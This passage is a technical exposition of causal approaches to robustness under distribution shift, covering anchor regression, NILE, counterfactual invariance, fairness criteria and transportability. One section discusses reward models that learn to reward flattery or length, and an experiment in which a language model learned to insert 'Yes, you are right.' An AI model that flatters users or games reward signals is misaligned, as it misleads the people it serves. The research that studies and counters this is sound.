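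[1 − (b − β)iσ]² + 1.

| Slope | Error if σ = 0.1 | Error if σ = 1 | Error if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 82 | 9,802 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 1 (the causal slope) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For any slope other than the causal slope β, the error grows without limit as σ increases. The causal slope's error is always 2, but the lowest possible error is always 1. So every slope has an error at least 1 above the lowest possible in some world that fits the training data, and generalisation is impossible. The same happens if i can take a range of values. For i between 1 and 3, the slope β + 1/(2σ) has a worst-case error of 1.25, while the causal slope still has an error of 2.

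None of this depends on γ. If γ is not zero, A is a valid instrument and the learner can work out β exactly, but it still can't work out σ. Unlike in the adaptation theorems, unlabelled test data would help here if the learner knew that the intervention had this form. The standard deviation of X after the intervention is iσ, which is all the learner needs to compute the best slope.

### Interventions that permit a guarantee

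Christiansen and colleagues describe two kinds of intervention that avoid this problem, and X := iH is neither kind. A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H, as when a hospital assigns doses at random. A confounding-preserving intervention lets H affect X only through the same noise term as in training, as when a hospital adds 5 mg to every dose.

They prove that generalisation is possible under three conditions. The training distribution must identify f on the training support, the interventions must not take X outside that support, and the set of interventions must either contain a confounding-removing one or consist entirely of confounding-preserving ones. In the confounding-preserving case, a learner that has identified f can subtract f(X) from Y to recover ξ, and subtract g(A) from X to recover the noise in X. This gives the joint distribution of the two noise terms,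 from which the learner can calculate the distribution that each intervention would produce.

With a confounding-removing intervention in the set, the causal function itself is worst-case optimal. To see why, write the risk of a predictor h under an intervention as

E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ·(f(X) − h(X))].

For h = f, the first and last terms are zero, so the causal function has risk E[ξ²] under every intervention. Under an intervention that makes X independent of H, the last term is zero for every h, so no predictor has a risk below E[ξ²]. If the set of interventions includes at least one of this kind, every predictor's worst-case risk is at least E[ξ²], and the causal function attains this minimum.

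The causal function f is also the unique worst-case optimum among linear functions if the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction. If the interventions are bounded and preserve the confounding, another function may do better, because the hidden cause still makes X informative about ξ. But any function whose worst-case risk is no higher than that of f has an average squared distance from f of at most 4E[ξ²] under every intervention.

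### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a method for choosing such a non-causal predictor in linear models. In their main example, A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, H and the other noise terms are standard normal, and

- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise.

The causal slope is 1. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of about 1.67, because a high X suggests a high H. In the test distribution, a constant t replaces A. A predictor with slope 1 + s then has an expected squared error of

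s²(t² + 2) − 4s + 5.

Anchor regression splits the prediction error into a part that A predicts and a remainder, then minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the part A predicts. (This γ is a tuning parameter, unrelated to the coefficient of A above.) In the example, the part A predicts is −sA, which becomes −st after the shift. Multiplying its mean square by γ therefore has the same effect as testing on a shift with t² = γ. The resulting slope, 1 + 2/(γ + 2), minimises the worst-case error over all shifts of size up to √γ.

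| Method | Slope | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Choosing γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to about 2.24. The resulting predictor still beats the causal slope up to a shift of about 3.46, and beyond that its error grows without limit. So the gain over the causal slope depends on correctly judging how large the shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor that is worst-case optimal for one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function on any smaller set, but can do worse if the real interventions go beyond the original set.

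The theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues covers any number of variables. It shows that the anchor regression objective equals the worst-case error over shifts, up to a strength set by γ, in the directions A moved the system during training. It also holds when A affects Y or H directly, which would make A an invalid instrument. The causal coefficients may then be unidentifiable, but the worst-case error over these shifts can still be identified.

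The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. If the shift in the example adds t to H instead of to X, the causal slope has an error of 4t² + 5, which is larger than the least-squares error of about 1.78t² + 3.22 for every t. The causal predictor is robust to interventions on X, but not to changes in the hidden cause H. Anchor regression can protect against these changes if A moved H in training.

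Hidden common causes also undermine IRM. In the example, the error of the causal predictor is correlated with X, so in each environment some other slope has a lower risk, and IRM's constraint rules out the causal slope. But the average of X times this error is 2 in every environment where only A changes. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, therefore look for a predictor for which this kind of average is equal across environments, rather than zero. In a simulation with true causal coefficients of 0 and 1, IRM estimated 0.75 and −0.76, while their condition gave 0.01 and 0.95. (The equations printed for this simulation would make the label constant, so the data presumably came from slightly different ones.)

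If the test data shift in a direction in which nothing shifted during training, causation and confounding are indistinguishable in that direction, as in worlds A and B. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study how well a learner can still do in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. For each predictor, they take the largest worst-case risk over all the models that fit the training data. The lowest value that any predictor achieves is the best guarantee available to any algorithm. They prove that existing robust methods can fall short of this guarantee in a linear model. On gene expression data, the existing methods fell further behind as the share of test data from unseen environments grew.

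### Inputs outside the training range

So far the learner has only had to know the causal function where there were training inputs. Suppose the training doses run from 0 to 10 mg and fatigue rises by one point per milligram. At 20 mg, the drug might add 20 points, or its effect might level off at 10 mg and add only 10. Both functions fit the training data perfectly, so the learner can't tell which is correct, even with a valid instrument and unlimited data.

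Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation to a region outside the training support is impossible if the causal function f can be any continuous function. For any predictor h and any number c, there is a model that fits the training data and under which the worst-case risk of h exceeds the optimum by at least c. The proof leaves f unchanged on the training support and sets it equal to h plus a large constant on part of the new region. If some intervention puts X there with positive probability, a large enough constant makes the risk of h as high as desired, while the risk of the new causal function is still only E[ξ²].

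The guarantee holds again if any two candidate functions that agree on the training support must agree everywhere. Linear functions meet this condition, as do differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support. Under this condition, generalisation is possible even to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training data, provided f is identifiable on the support and the interventions are of the kinds described above.

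A weaker assumption gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than K, and every test input lies within δ of the training support. Two candidates that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ at a test input. If all the interventions remove confounding, a predictor that equals f on the support and has the same slope limit has a worst-case risk within 4K²δ² of the optimum. With K = 1, this bound is 0.04 for δ = 0.1 and 4 for δ = 1. Another remedy is to widen the training range. Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation, which adds rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, as a way to do this.

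### New values of the exogenous variable

A similar limit applies when the test distributions come from interventions on A, because an unseen value of A may shift X by an unknown amount even if f is linear. In the anchor regression example, the learner sees only A = −1 and A = 1. Suppose the test distributions set A to any value between −3 and 3, and the effect of A on X can be any continuous function g.

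If g(a) = a, the largest shift in X is 3 and the best slope is about 1.18. If g bends upwards outside the training values and reaches 30, the best slope is about 1.002, and a slope of 1.18 has a worst-case error of about 34. The causal slope has a worst-case error of 5 in both cases, but the lowest achievable in the first case is 4.64. Since g could reach any height, every slope except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large error, and the causal slope is not optimal either. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for linear f whenever there is hidden confounding and the new values of A fill some region outside its training support. A new hospital poses the same problem if A records which hospital each patient attended.

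Anchor regression avoids the problem by assuming that the anchors A act linearly. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) extends the method to non-linear f but keeps this assumption.

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, also assume a linear effect of A on X, and show that a learner can sometimes find the worst-case optimal predictor without being able to identify f. In a version of one of their examples, V₁, V₂ and a further noise term are independent standard normal variables, and

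- X₁ := A + V₁
- X₂ := A + V₂
- Y := X₁ + V₁ + noise.

The learner can recover V₁ and V₂ in training by subtracting A. But because V₁ = X₁ − X₂ + V₂, it can't tell whether the causal function is X₁, with V₁ as the confounding term, or 2X₁ − X₂, with V₂ as the confounding term. The difference X₁ − X₂ equals V₁ − V₂, so changes in A don't affect it, and the learner can safely use it to predict the confounding term. The best prediction of V₁ is half the difference, and the best prediction of V₂ is minus half the difference. Adding the predicted term to the corresponding causal function gives 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ in both cases. This predictor's error is 1.5 however A changes, compared with 2 for either candidate causal function.

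A non-linear predictor can appear invariant in training without being so. In another example from Gnecco and colleagues, X := A + V and Y := V + U, where V and U are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and A is −1 or 1 in training. The rule that predicts X − 1 for positive X and X + 1 otherwise recovers V exactly. Its errors have the same distribution for both training values of A, with a mean square of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for always predicting zero. Gnecco and colleagues show that the rule fails at A = 3. It also fails at A = 0, where its mean squared error is 4/3, even though all the inputs lie within the training range. Their guarantee therefore requires either that the training distribution covers the test distributions, including the values of A, or that the candidate functions extrapolate in a known way.

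### A method that combines the assumptions

Christiansen and colleagues propose a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), which relies on these assumptions. It uses A as an instrument to identify the causal function f, assumes that f is linear outside the training range, and targets sets of interventions that include a confounding-removing intervention. The causal function is then worst-case optimal, so NILE only has to estimate f.

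NILE fits a smooth curve by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the part of the error that A predicts. If the penalty is too small, confounding biases the curve, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes needlessly noisy. NILE uses the smallest penalty at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between A and the errors. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, if the class of curves is correctly specified and some technical conditions hold, the worst-case risk of the estimate approaches the optimum as the sample grows.

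In simulations with 200 training examples, NILE was compared with a regression that, like NILE, extrapolated linearly but ignored confounding, and with a flexible instrumental-variable method with no assumption about extrapolation. Without confounding, NILE's selected penalty weight was near zero, and it behaved like the regression. With strong confounding, the flexible method was slightly better than NILE within the training range, but NILE was clearly better for interventions well beyond it.

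The true functions in these simulations continued in a straight line outside the training range. When Christiansen and colleagues made them curve there, NILE's worst-case error rose with the curvature, though linear extrapolation still worked better than what the flexible method did instead.

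## Why the right debiasing penalty depends on what causes what

Sometimes the training data record the spurious attribute Z itself, such as the scanner used for a medical image or the category of a reviewed product. Z is available during training, but the finished predictor receives only the input X. There are two natural ways to penalise dependence of the predictions on Z, and they conflict. Which one is right depends on how Z came to be associated with the label.

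### Counterfactual invariance

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give the example of a film review in which someone changes an actor's name and nothing else. The review's sentiment is the same, so a sentiment classifier should give the same answer. To state this in general, let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, with probability 1,

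f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Veitch and colleagues introduced this definition in 2021. It compares two versions of the same case, but a dataset normally contains only one, and the other can be hard to write. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is very difficult to turn a response of length 100 into a counterfactual response of length 50. Most methods therefore enforce a weaker condition, a statistical independence that every invariant predictor must satisfy.

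The independence follows from the causal structure. Let X⊥ be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only X⊥, so if X⊥ is independent of Z, its predictions are too.

- In anti-causal data, the label causes X⊥, and Z is associated with the label through confounding or selection. Every link between X⊥ and Z runs through the label. The predictions must therefore be independent of Z among cases with the same label.
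- In causal data with confounding, X⊥ causes the label, and a hidden variable affects both the label and Z. X⊥ and Z have separate origins, so the predictions must be independent of Z outright. They need not be independent among cases with the same label. If the label is 1 although X⊥ points to 0, the hidden variable probably pushed the label up, which says something about Z.

A marginal penalty adds a term to the training loss that measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z. A conditional penalty measures the same difference separately among examples that share a label.

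### Why the two conditions conflict

Suppose Y, Z and a stable feature S are each 0 or 1, and Z does not affect S. Consider two worlds.

- Anti-causal: Y is a fair coin toss. S and Z each agree with Y 70% of the time, independently of each other.
- Causal with confounding: S and a hidden variable C are independent fair coin tosses, and Z equals C. Y copies S 40% of the time, copies C 40% of the time, and is a fair coin toss otherwise.

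S and Z each agree with the label 70% of the time in the second world too. The predictor that outputs S is counterfactually invariant in both worlds, but it satisfies a different condition in each.

| How often the predictor outputs 1 | Anti-causal | Causal with confounding |
|---|---|---|
| When Z = 1 | 58% | 50% |
| When Z = 0 | 42% | 50% |
| When Y = 1 and Z = 1 | 70% | 64% |
| When Y = 1 and Z = 0 | 70% | 83% |

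No informative predictor of a binary label can satisfy both conditions if Z and the label are associated. If f is independent of Z given the label, then

P(f = 1 | Z = z) = P(f = 1 | Y = 0) + P(Y = 1 | Z = z) · [P(f = 1 | Y = 1) − P(f = 1 | Y = 0)].

The marginal condition requires the left side to be the same for every z. Since P(Y = 1 | Z = z) varies with z, the bracket must be zero, so the predictor outputs 1 equally often for both labels.

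The wrong penalty can even make a predictor use Z. Suppose the input reveals Z, as a photograph reveals its background, and a learner enforces the marginal condition in the anti-causal world. A rule that ignores Z can satisfy this condition only by ignoring S too, and is then right half the time. A better rule follows S but reverses its answer about 14% of the time when S and Z agree. This rule outputs 1 half the time for either value of Z and is right 64.5% of the time, the most the condition allows. Its accuracy ranges from 60% if Z always agrees with the label to 74% if Z never does, whereas following S is right 70% of the time however often Z agrees with the label.

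Veitch and colleagues report that experiments on text classification support their theory that different causal structures call for different penalties.

### What invariance guarantees under a shift

Suppose the data are anti-causal, and a shift changes how often each value of Z occurs with each label, but not the overall frequency of the labels or how they produce X⊥. Then the joint distribution of X⊥ and the label is unchanged, and so is the risk of every counterfactually invariant predictor.

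In the causal world, the risk also stays the same if only the link between the hidden variable and Z changes, but a change in the hidden variable itself is more serious. In the example, the label is 1 in 30% of training cases with S = 0. If C were always 1, this share would rise to 50%, so the probabilities output by an invariant predictor would be badly wrong.

A predictor's risk can be constant and still high, since a predictor that ignores the input is also invariant. The best invariant predictor is worst-case optimal if its risk is the same on all the test distributions considered and, on at least one of them, no predictor has a lower risk. This happens, for instance, if one of the distributions makes Z independent of the label and X adds no information about the label once X⊥ and Z are known. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction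 and Group Fairness*, call an association with this last property "purely spurious". The property fails if, say, a phrase expresses praise in one genre and mockery in another, because the information the phrase carries then depends on Z.

### The same conflict in fairness

Anthis and Veitch study the case where Z is a protected attribute such as race or gender. Counterfactual invariance is then called counterfactual fairness, and the marginal and conditional conditions are called demographic parity and equalised odds. Another common criterion, calibration, requires the label to be independent of the attribute among cases with the same prediction. Anthis and Veitch match each criterion to a source of the association.

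| Source of the association | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether a crime is prosecuted, but not whether a person commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social status both affect who has a laboratory test | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its own customers, whose finances and group both affected their choice of bank | Calibration |

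The stated result is that in each context, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the criterion. This assumes that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness.

The claim about calibration also holds only if the predictor keeps all the information X⊥ contains about the label. Suppose loan applicants fall into three credit bands with repayment rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, and group membership does not affect the band. A rule that approves the top two bands is then counterfactually fair. But if selection leaves one group's approved applicants mostly in the middle band and the other group's mostly in the top band, the two groups' approved applicants repay at different rates, so the rule is not calibrated.

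Anthis and Veitch also prove that fairness need not reduce accuracy. With selection on the predictors, the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest risk on the biased training data also has the lowest risk of any predictor on data without the selection. The same is true of selection on the label if each label is equally frequent in both distributions. They find no such simple condition for measurement error, because the training labels are wrong.

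### Four kinds of shift

Wang and Veitch (2022) observe in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that methods that seek invariant representations generally contradict one another, and that none consistently improves results on realistic benchmarks. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) offer an explanation in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their main model, the stable features cause the label, and the stable features and the attributes together produce the input. They distinguish four kinds of shift by how an attribute relates to the label.

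| Kind of shift | Relation between attribute and label | Are stable features independent of the attribute? | Are they independent of it given the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | The label causes the attribute | No | Yes |
| Confounded | A hidden variable causes both | Yes | No |
| Selected | Both affect which cases enter the data | No | Yes |

Even when the stable features are known to cause the label, the right penalty depends on what determines the attribute. In Colored MNIST, for example, the shift is causal because its makers chose each image's colour according to its label.

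Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition on the stable features, the attributes and the label is valid for all four kinds. The table shows this for the marginal and conditional conditions. They then argue that if a predictor violates a condition that the stable features satisfy, its risk must change under some shift in the relation between attribute and label. An algorithm that always imposes the same condition will therefore fail on some kind of shift. IRM is such an algorithm because it always requires the label to be independent of the environment given the representation.

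The second part of the argument has exceptions. A predictor's average loss may be the same for every value of the attribute even though its outputs vary, and a constant predictor satisfies every condition. The theorem also applies only to algorithms that use a fixed condition. If the kind of shift is known, an algorithm can use a condition that suits it. CACM, a method proposed by Kaur and colleagues, does this by applying the penalty that matches the user's description of how each attribute relates to the label.

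### What the wrong penalty costs

Kaur and colleagues tested the penalties on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. They made the lighting depend on the category, with a correlation of 0.9 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other, and removed the correlation in the test environment. This is a causal shift, so the penalty should be conditional on the label. The environments also contained different toys, so the stable features depend on the environment. The penalty should therefore compare only images with the same label and environment.

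| Independence from lighting that the penalty enforces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Outright | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

In Colored MNIST, where all environments draw digits from the same distribution, taking account of the environment made little difference. Accuracy was 69.7% with the penalty applied within each label and 70.4% with it applied within each combination of label and environment.

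Kaur and colleagues tuned every method, including the penalty's weight, with validation data from the test distribution. Such tuning can limit the harm from a wrong penalty by keeping its weight low, so although all the penalties improved on ERM, a wrong penalty may not be better than none without it. When they varied the weight directly, accuracy with the penalty applied within each environment fell below 40% at high weights, while accuracy with the right penalty stayed about the same. A user without labelled data from the test distribution would have no reliable way to find a harmless weight.

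The comparisons with other methods are also uneven on small NORB and Colored MNIST, where CACM received the lighting or colour of each image and the other methods received only the environment. The comparison on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, is fairer because every method had the background labels. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, CACM scored 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the next-best method and 66.0% for ERM.

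In another small NORB task, the lighting depended on the category while the camera angle varied independently of it. CACM scored 69.6% when given this information, but 65.1% when Kaur and colleagues swapped the descriptions of lighting and camera angle. ERM scored 64.0%, so CACM lost most of its advantage over ERM when given the wrong causal information.

### When the data reveal the kind of shift

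A standard statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. The other three kinds of shift are harder to tell apart. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure that works if the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, all attributes are recorded, and all attributes associated with the label have the same kind of relation to it:

1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attributes, the shift is selected.
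2. If not, but the input is independent of the environment given the attributes and the label, the shift is causal.
3. Otherwise, the shift is confounded.

The tests work because fixing the value of a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. In a causal shift, the environment and the label both affect the attribute, so they become associated once the attribute is fixed. Fixing the label too makes the environment and the stable features independent. In a confounded shift, the hidden variable keeps them associated even then.

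The first test also assumes that the selection rule is the same in every environment. In Kaur and colleagues' own synthetic example of a selected shift, the rule changes. Before they add label noise, an attribute value of 3 always occurs with label 1 in one training environment but sometimes occurs with label 2 in the other. The label therefore depends on the environment even when the attribute is fixed, so the procedure would not classify the shift as selected.

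If the stable features vary between environments, as the toys in small NORB do, an algorithm cannot tell from the data whether a shift is causal, confounded or selected, so the user has to specify which it is. Kaur and colleagues think users can usually do this, because it requires much less than a full causal graph. For example, in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by their logical relation, contradictory pairs often contain negation words, and the contradiction is the reason for the negation. In a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, differences in staining are unrelated to whether a slide shows a tumour.

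The right penalty is less clear for a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, in which some combinations of region and label are over-represented because those images were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues classify region as confounded because nobody used the label to decide where to take images. But someone could reasonably describe convenience sampling as selection, which calls for the opposite penalty.

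### Penalties for reward models

Recent work applies these penalties to reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If people tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery even when it doesn't make a response better.

Wang and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the spurious attribute directly influences the human's preference. The graph implies the marginal condition, because the attribute and the part of the response it doesn't affect are connected only through the preference label, which both influence. They also tried a conditional penalty, which they applied separately to preferred and rejected responses.

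One experiment tested for flattery by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. A language model trained on the resulting rewards then generated 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. That share was 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

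Kaur and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason for the difference. In this experiment, the preference label determined where the phrase went, so the shift is causal and calls for the conditional penalty. Wang and colleagues give a graph that describes real annotators who are swayed by flattery, but they built these data differently.

Their other results were mixed. They trained classifiers on reviews in which a topic, such as food or price, was associated with positive sentiment. The conditional penalty left the smallest bias in eight of nine comparisons, but its average accuracy on film reviews that mentioned the topic was about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the marginal penalty. The marginal penalty also gave the lowest overall score on a test of demographic discrimination.

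*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. On preferred responses to mathematical problems, the average reward hardly varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups. This result does not show how the reward for a given response would change if that response were longer.

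### Independence without invariance

Fawkes and Evans show how much these two properties can differ. Suppose Z and U are independent fair coin tosses, and a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its output is 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so it is independent of Z. Yet changing Z always reverses the output.

More generally, if an attribute Z is binary, the output in each case may always be 0, always be 1, copy Z or reverse Z. If Z is assigned at random, the output is independent of Z whenever the copying and reversing cases are equally common, but we can't tell from the data how common they are. If the output is 1 half the time regardless of Z, the share of cases in which changing Z changes the output could be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions can bound this share, but the frequency of the outputs can. For example,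 if a classifier outputs 1 in 90% of cases regardless of Z, at most 20% of its outputs can depend on Z.

They also show that if all the variables are discrete, then for almost every choice of a causal model's probabilities, a non-constant function is exactly invariant only if Z affects none of its inputs. If Z affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. This is because invariance amounts to a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities, which holds either always or almost never.

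How much this matters depends on whether the probabilities in real data resemble randomly chosen ones. Suppose X := 2Z + N, where Z and N are each 0 or 1. Z affects X, but whether X is odd depends only on N, so a function of X can recover N exactly. If Z sometimes added 1 instead of 2, this would no longer work. Replacing a name in a review is much closer to the first case than changing a person's race or gender, because the other words in the review stay the same, while race or gender could affect almost everything else in the person's record.

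Faithfulness would exclude the coin-toss classifier, which relies on an exact cancellation. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in naturally occurring data, but a penalty rewards the learner for finding one during training. The rule that reversed 14% of its answers satisfied the marginal condition through a cancellation of this kind.

Independence can still protect accuracy. Suppose a predictor's outputs are independent of Z given the label. For a shift that changes only how often each value of Z occurs with each label,

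P_test(f | Y) = Σ_z P_train(f | Y, Z = z) · P_test(Z = z | Y).

The first factor is the same for every z, so the distribution of outputs for each label doesn't change, and neither does the error rate for each label. This holds even if changing Z would alter many individual predictions. That is enough for someone who cares only about average accuracy, but not for a loan applicant who wants to know whether a different gender would have changed the decision.

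Testing individual predictions requires counterfactual inputs. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses an image generator to alter medical images, then applies statistical tests to the outputs of an already trained model. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses generated images in training. If one variable in the image causes another, changing the effect should leave the predicted cause unchanged, while changing the cause should alter the predicted effect. Both approaches depend on the generator making the intended changes and no others.

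### Why matching within each class can fail

The formula for P_test(f | Y) covers only values of Z that occur in training. A new value adds a term that the training penalty does not constrain. This is a serious limitation when Z is the environment, because the test environment is usually new. A popular family of methods nevertheless learns representations whose distribution given the label is the same in every training environment.

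*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives a simple example of how this goes wrong. The label is 1 when a stable feature *c* is at least 0. The learner observes *c* + *a* and *a*, where *a* is a constant that differs between environments. Within each label, *c* is uniformly distributed over a range that also differs between environments.

| Environment | a | c when label is 1 | c when label is 0 | c + a when label is 1 | c + a when label is 0 |
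|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Second training | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Given the label, c + a has the same distribution in both training environments, so it satisfies the matching condition. A classifier that outputs 1 when c + a is at least 1.5 makes no training errors. In the test environment, it is right on only 25% of cases with label 1 and on 62.5% of all cases if the labels are equally common. Subtracting a would recover c and give perfect accuracy in every environment, but the penalty rules out c because the distribution of c within each label differs between the training environments, which violates the matching condition.

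Mahajan and colleagues prove that if the stable feature has the same distribution within each label in every environment, the representation contains no information about the environment beyond what the stable feature gives. This condition was not enough in practice. In a synthetic task that satisfied it, a simple spurious feature agreed perfectly with the label in one training environment, slightly less well in the other, and not at all in the test. Three methods that matched distributions within each class had test accuracies between 56% and 65%, compared with 58% for ERM. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the simple feature first and kept it, because a network can adjust how it represents that feature until the distributions match.

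One alternative is to match individual inputs instead of whole classes. Two photographs of the same object from different angles share their stable features, so they should have the same representation. In the synthetic task, pairing inputs with the same value of the stable feature raised test accuracy to 78%, though this required knowing that value. Data augmentation supplies such pairs automatically, since the original and the altered image show the same object. When the pairs are unknown, the matching algorithm tries to infer them, starting from random pairs within each class. On rotated images of digits and clothing, about half of the ten closest matches it found for an image were correct.

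Even knowing which inputs show the same object is not enough to identify the stable features. Mahajan and colleagues prove that different choices of stable features can produce exactly the same data, including data from interventions on the environment.

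## What causal knowledge makes possible, and whether robustness requires it

Choosing the right debiasing penalty requires knowing what causes what, and often the user has to supply that knowledge because the data do not contain it. A general theorem explains why. It concerns three layers of questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

- Seeing: how likely is recovery among patients who took a drug?
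- Doing: how likely would recovery be if everyone took it? Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X = 1)), the distribution of Y after an intervention that sets X to 1.
- Imagining: would a particular patient who took the drug and died have lived without it?

A fully specified structural causal model answers questions at all three layers of Pearl's hierarchy, which are observational, interventional and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the observational and interventional layers, because every model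 has a counterpart with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions.

If the observed variables depend on one another, the counterpart is easy to build with a single hidden variable that produces all of them with the right joint distribution, while none of them affects any other. If they are independent, the counterpart has to contain an effect that never shows up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment X, recovery Y, and two independent fair coin tosses, U₁ and U₂.

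- World A: X := U₁ and Y := U₂. The treatment does nothing.
- World B: X is 1 if U₁ = U₂ and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X and U₂ are both 1.

In world B, patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 recover only if they receive the treatment. But their coins don't match, so they never receive it, and the benefit doesn't appear in the data. All four combinations of X and Y have probability 1/4 in both worlds. If a hospital then treats everyone, half of the patients recover in world A and three quarters in world B.

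A small change to world B makes the treatment harmful. In the changed world, patients with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 recover only if they are untreated, and U₁ alone decides recovery for everyone else. The data are still the same, but treating everyone now lowers the recovery rate to one quarter. Any rule for predicting recovery among the treated has error rates in the two worlds that add up to 1, so no learner can guarantee better than chance in both.

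Observational answers can lack much of the information in interventional answers. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which a constant number of bits can describe the observational answers, but describing the interventional answers requires a number of bits proportional to n².

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their theorem. Partial knowledge of the model, often a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, can be enough to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data.

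### Transporting a result to another population

In another of their examples, a quarter of patients have a hidden resistance to a disease, and 95% of the resistant patients, but no others, have high blood pressure. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

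In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if a second hospital gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if it gave the drug to no one, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors mostly give it to the patients it helps.

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to determine when someone can calculate such figures for a new population from data on an old one. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) describe the theory's main tool, the selection diagram, in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. It is a causal diagram with an extra node S that points at every variable whose mechanism (its equation and the distribution of its noise) may differ between the two populations. The user assumes that all other mechanisms are the same in both.

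A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the training data determine its value in the test population. One way to show this is with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. Each rule applies only if certain variables are separated in the diagram, meaning that no path of arrows between them can carry an association. The quantity is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression that contains only quantities available from the data.

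In the drug example, S points only at treatment. Write z for whether the patient has the symptom.

1. Everyone in the second hospital receives the drug, so the survival rate is Σ_z P_test(z) · P_test(survival | drug, z).
2. The treatment does not affect the symptom, and the symptom's mechanism is unchanged, so P_test(z) = P_train(z).
3. Doctors in the first hospital used nothing but the symptom and chance. Among patients with the same z, treatment therefore carries no information about resistance, and P_test(survival | drug, z) = P_train(survival | drug, z).

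In the records, 23.75% of patients have the symptom. Among treated patients, all of those with the symptom survived, as did 1.64% of those without it. The survival rate in the second hospital is therefore 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 25%, which is correct. The data alone would not justify step 3, which relies on the absence of an arrow from resistance to treatment and would fail if doctors could also sense which patients were resistant.

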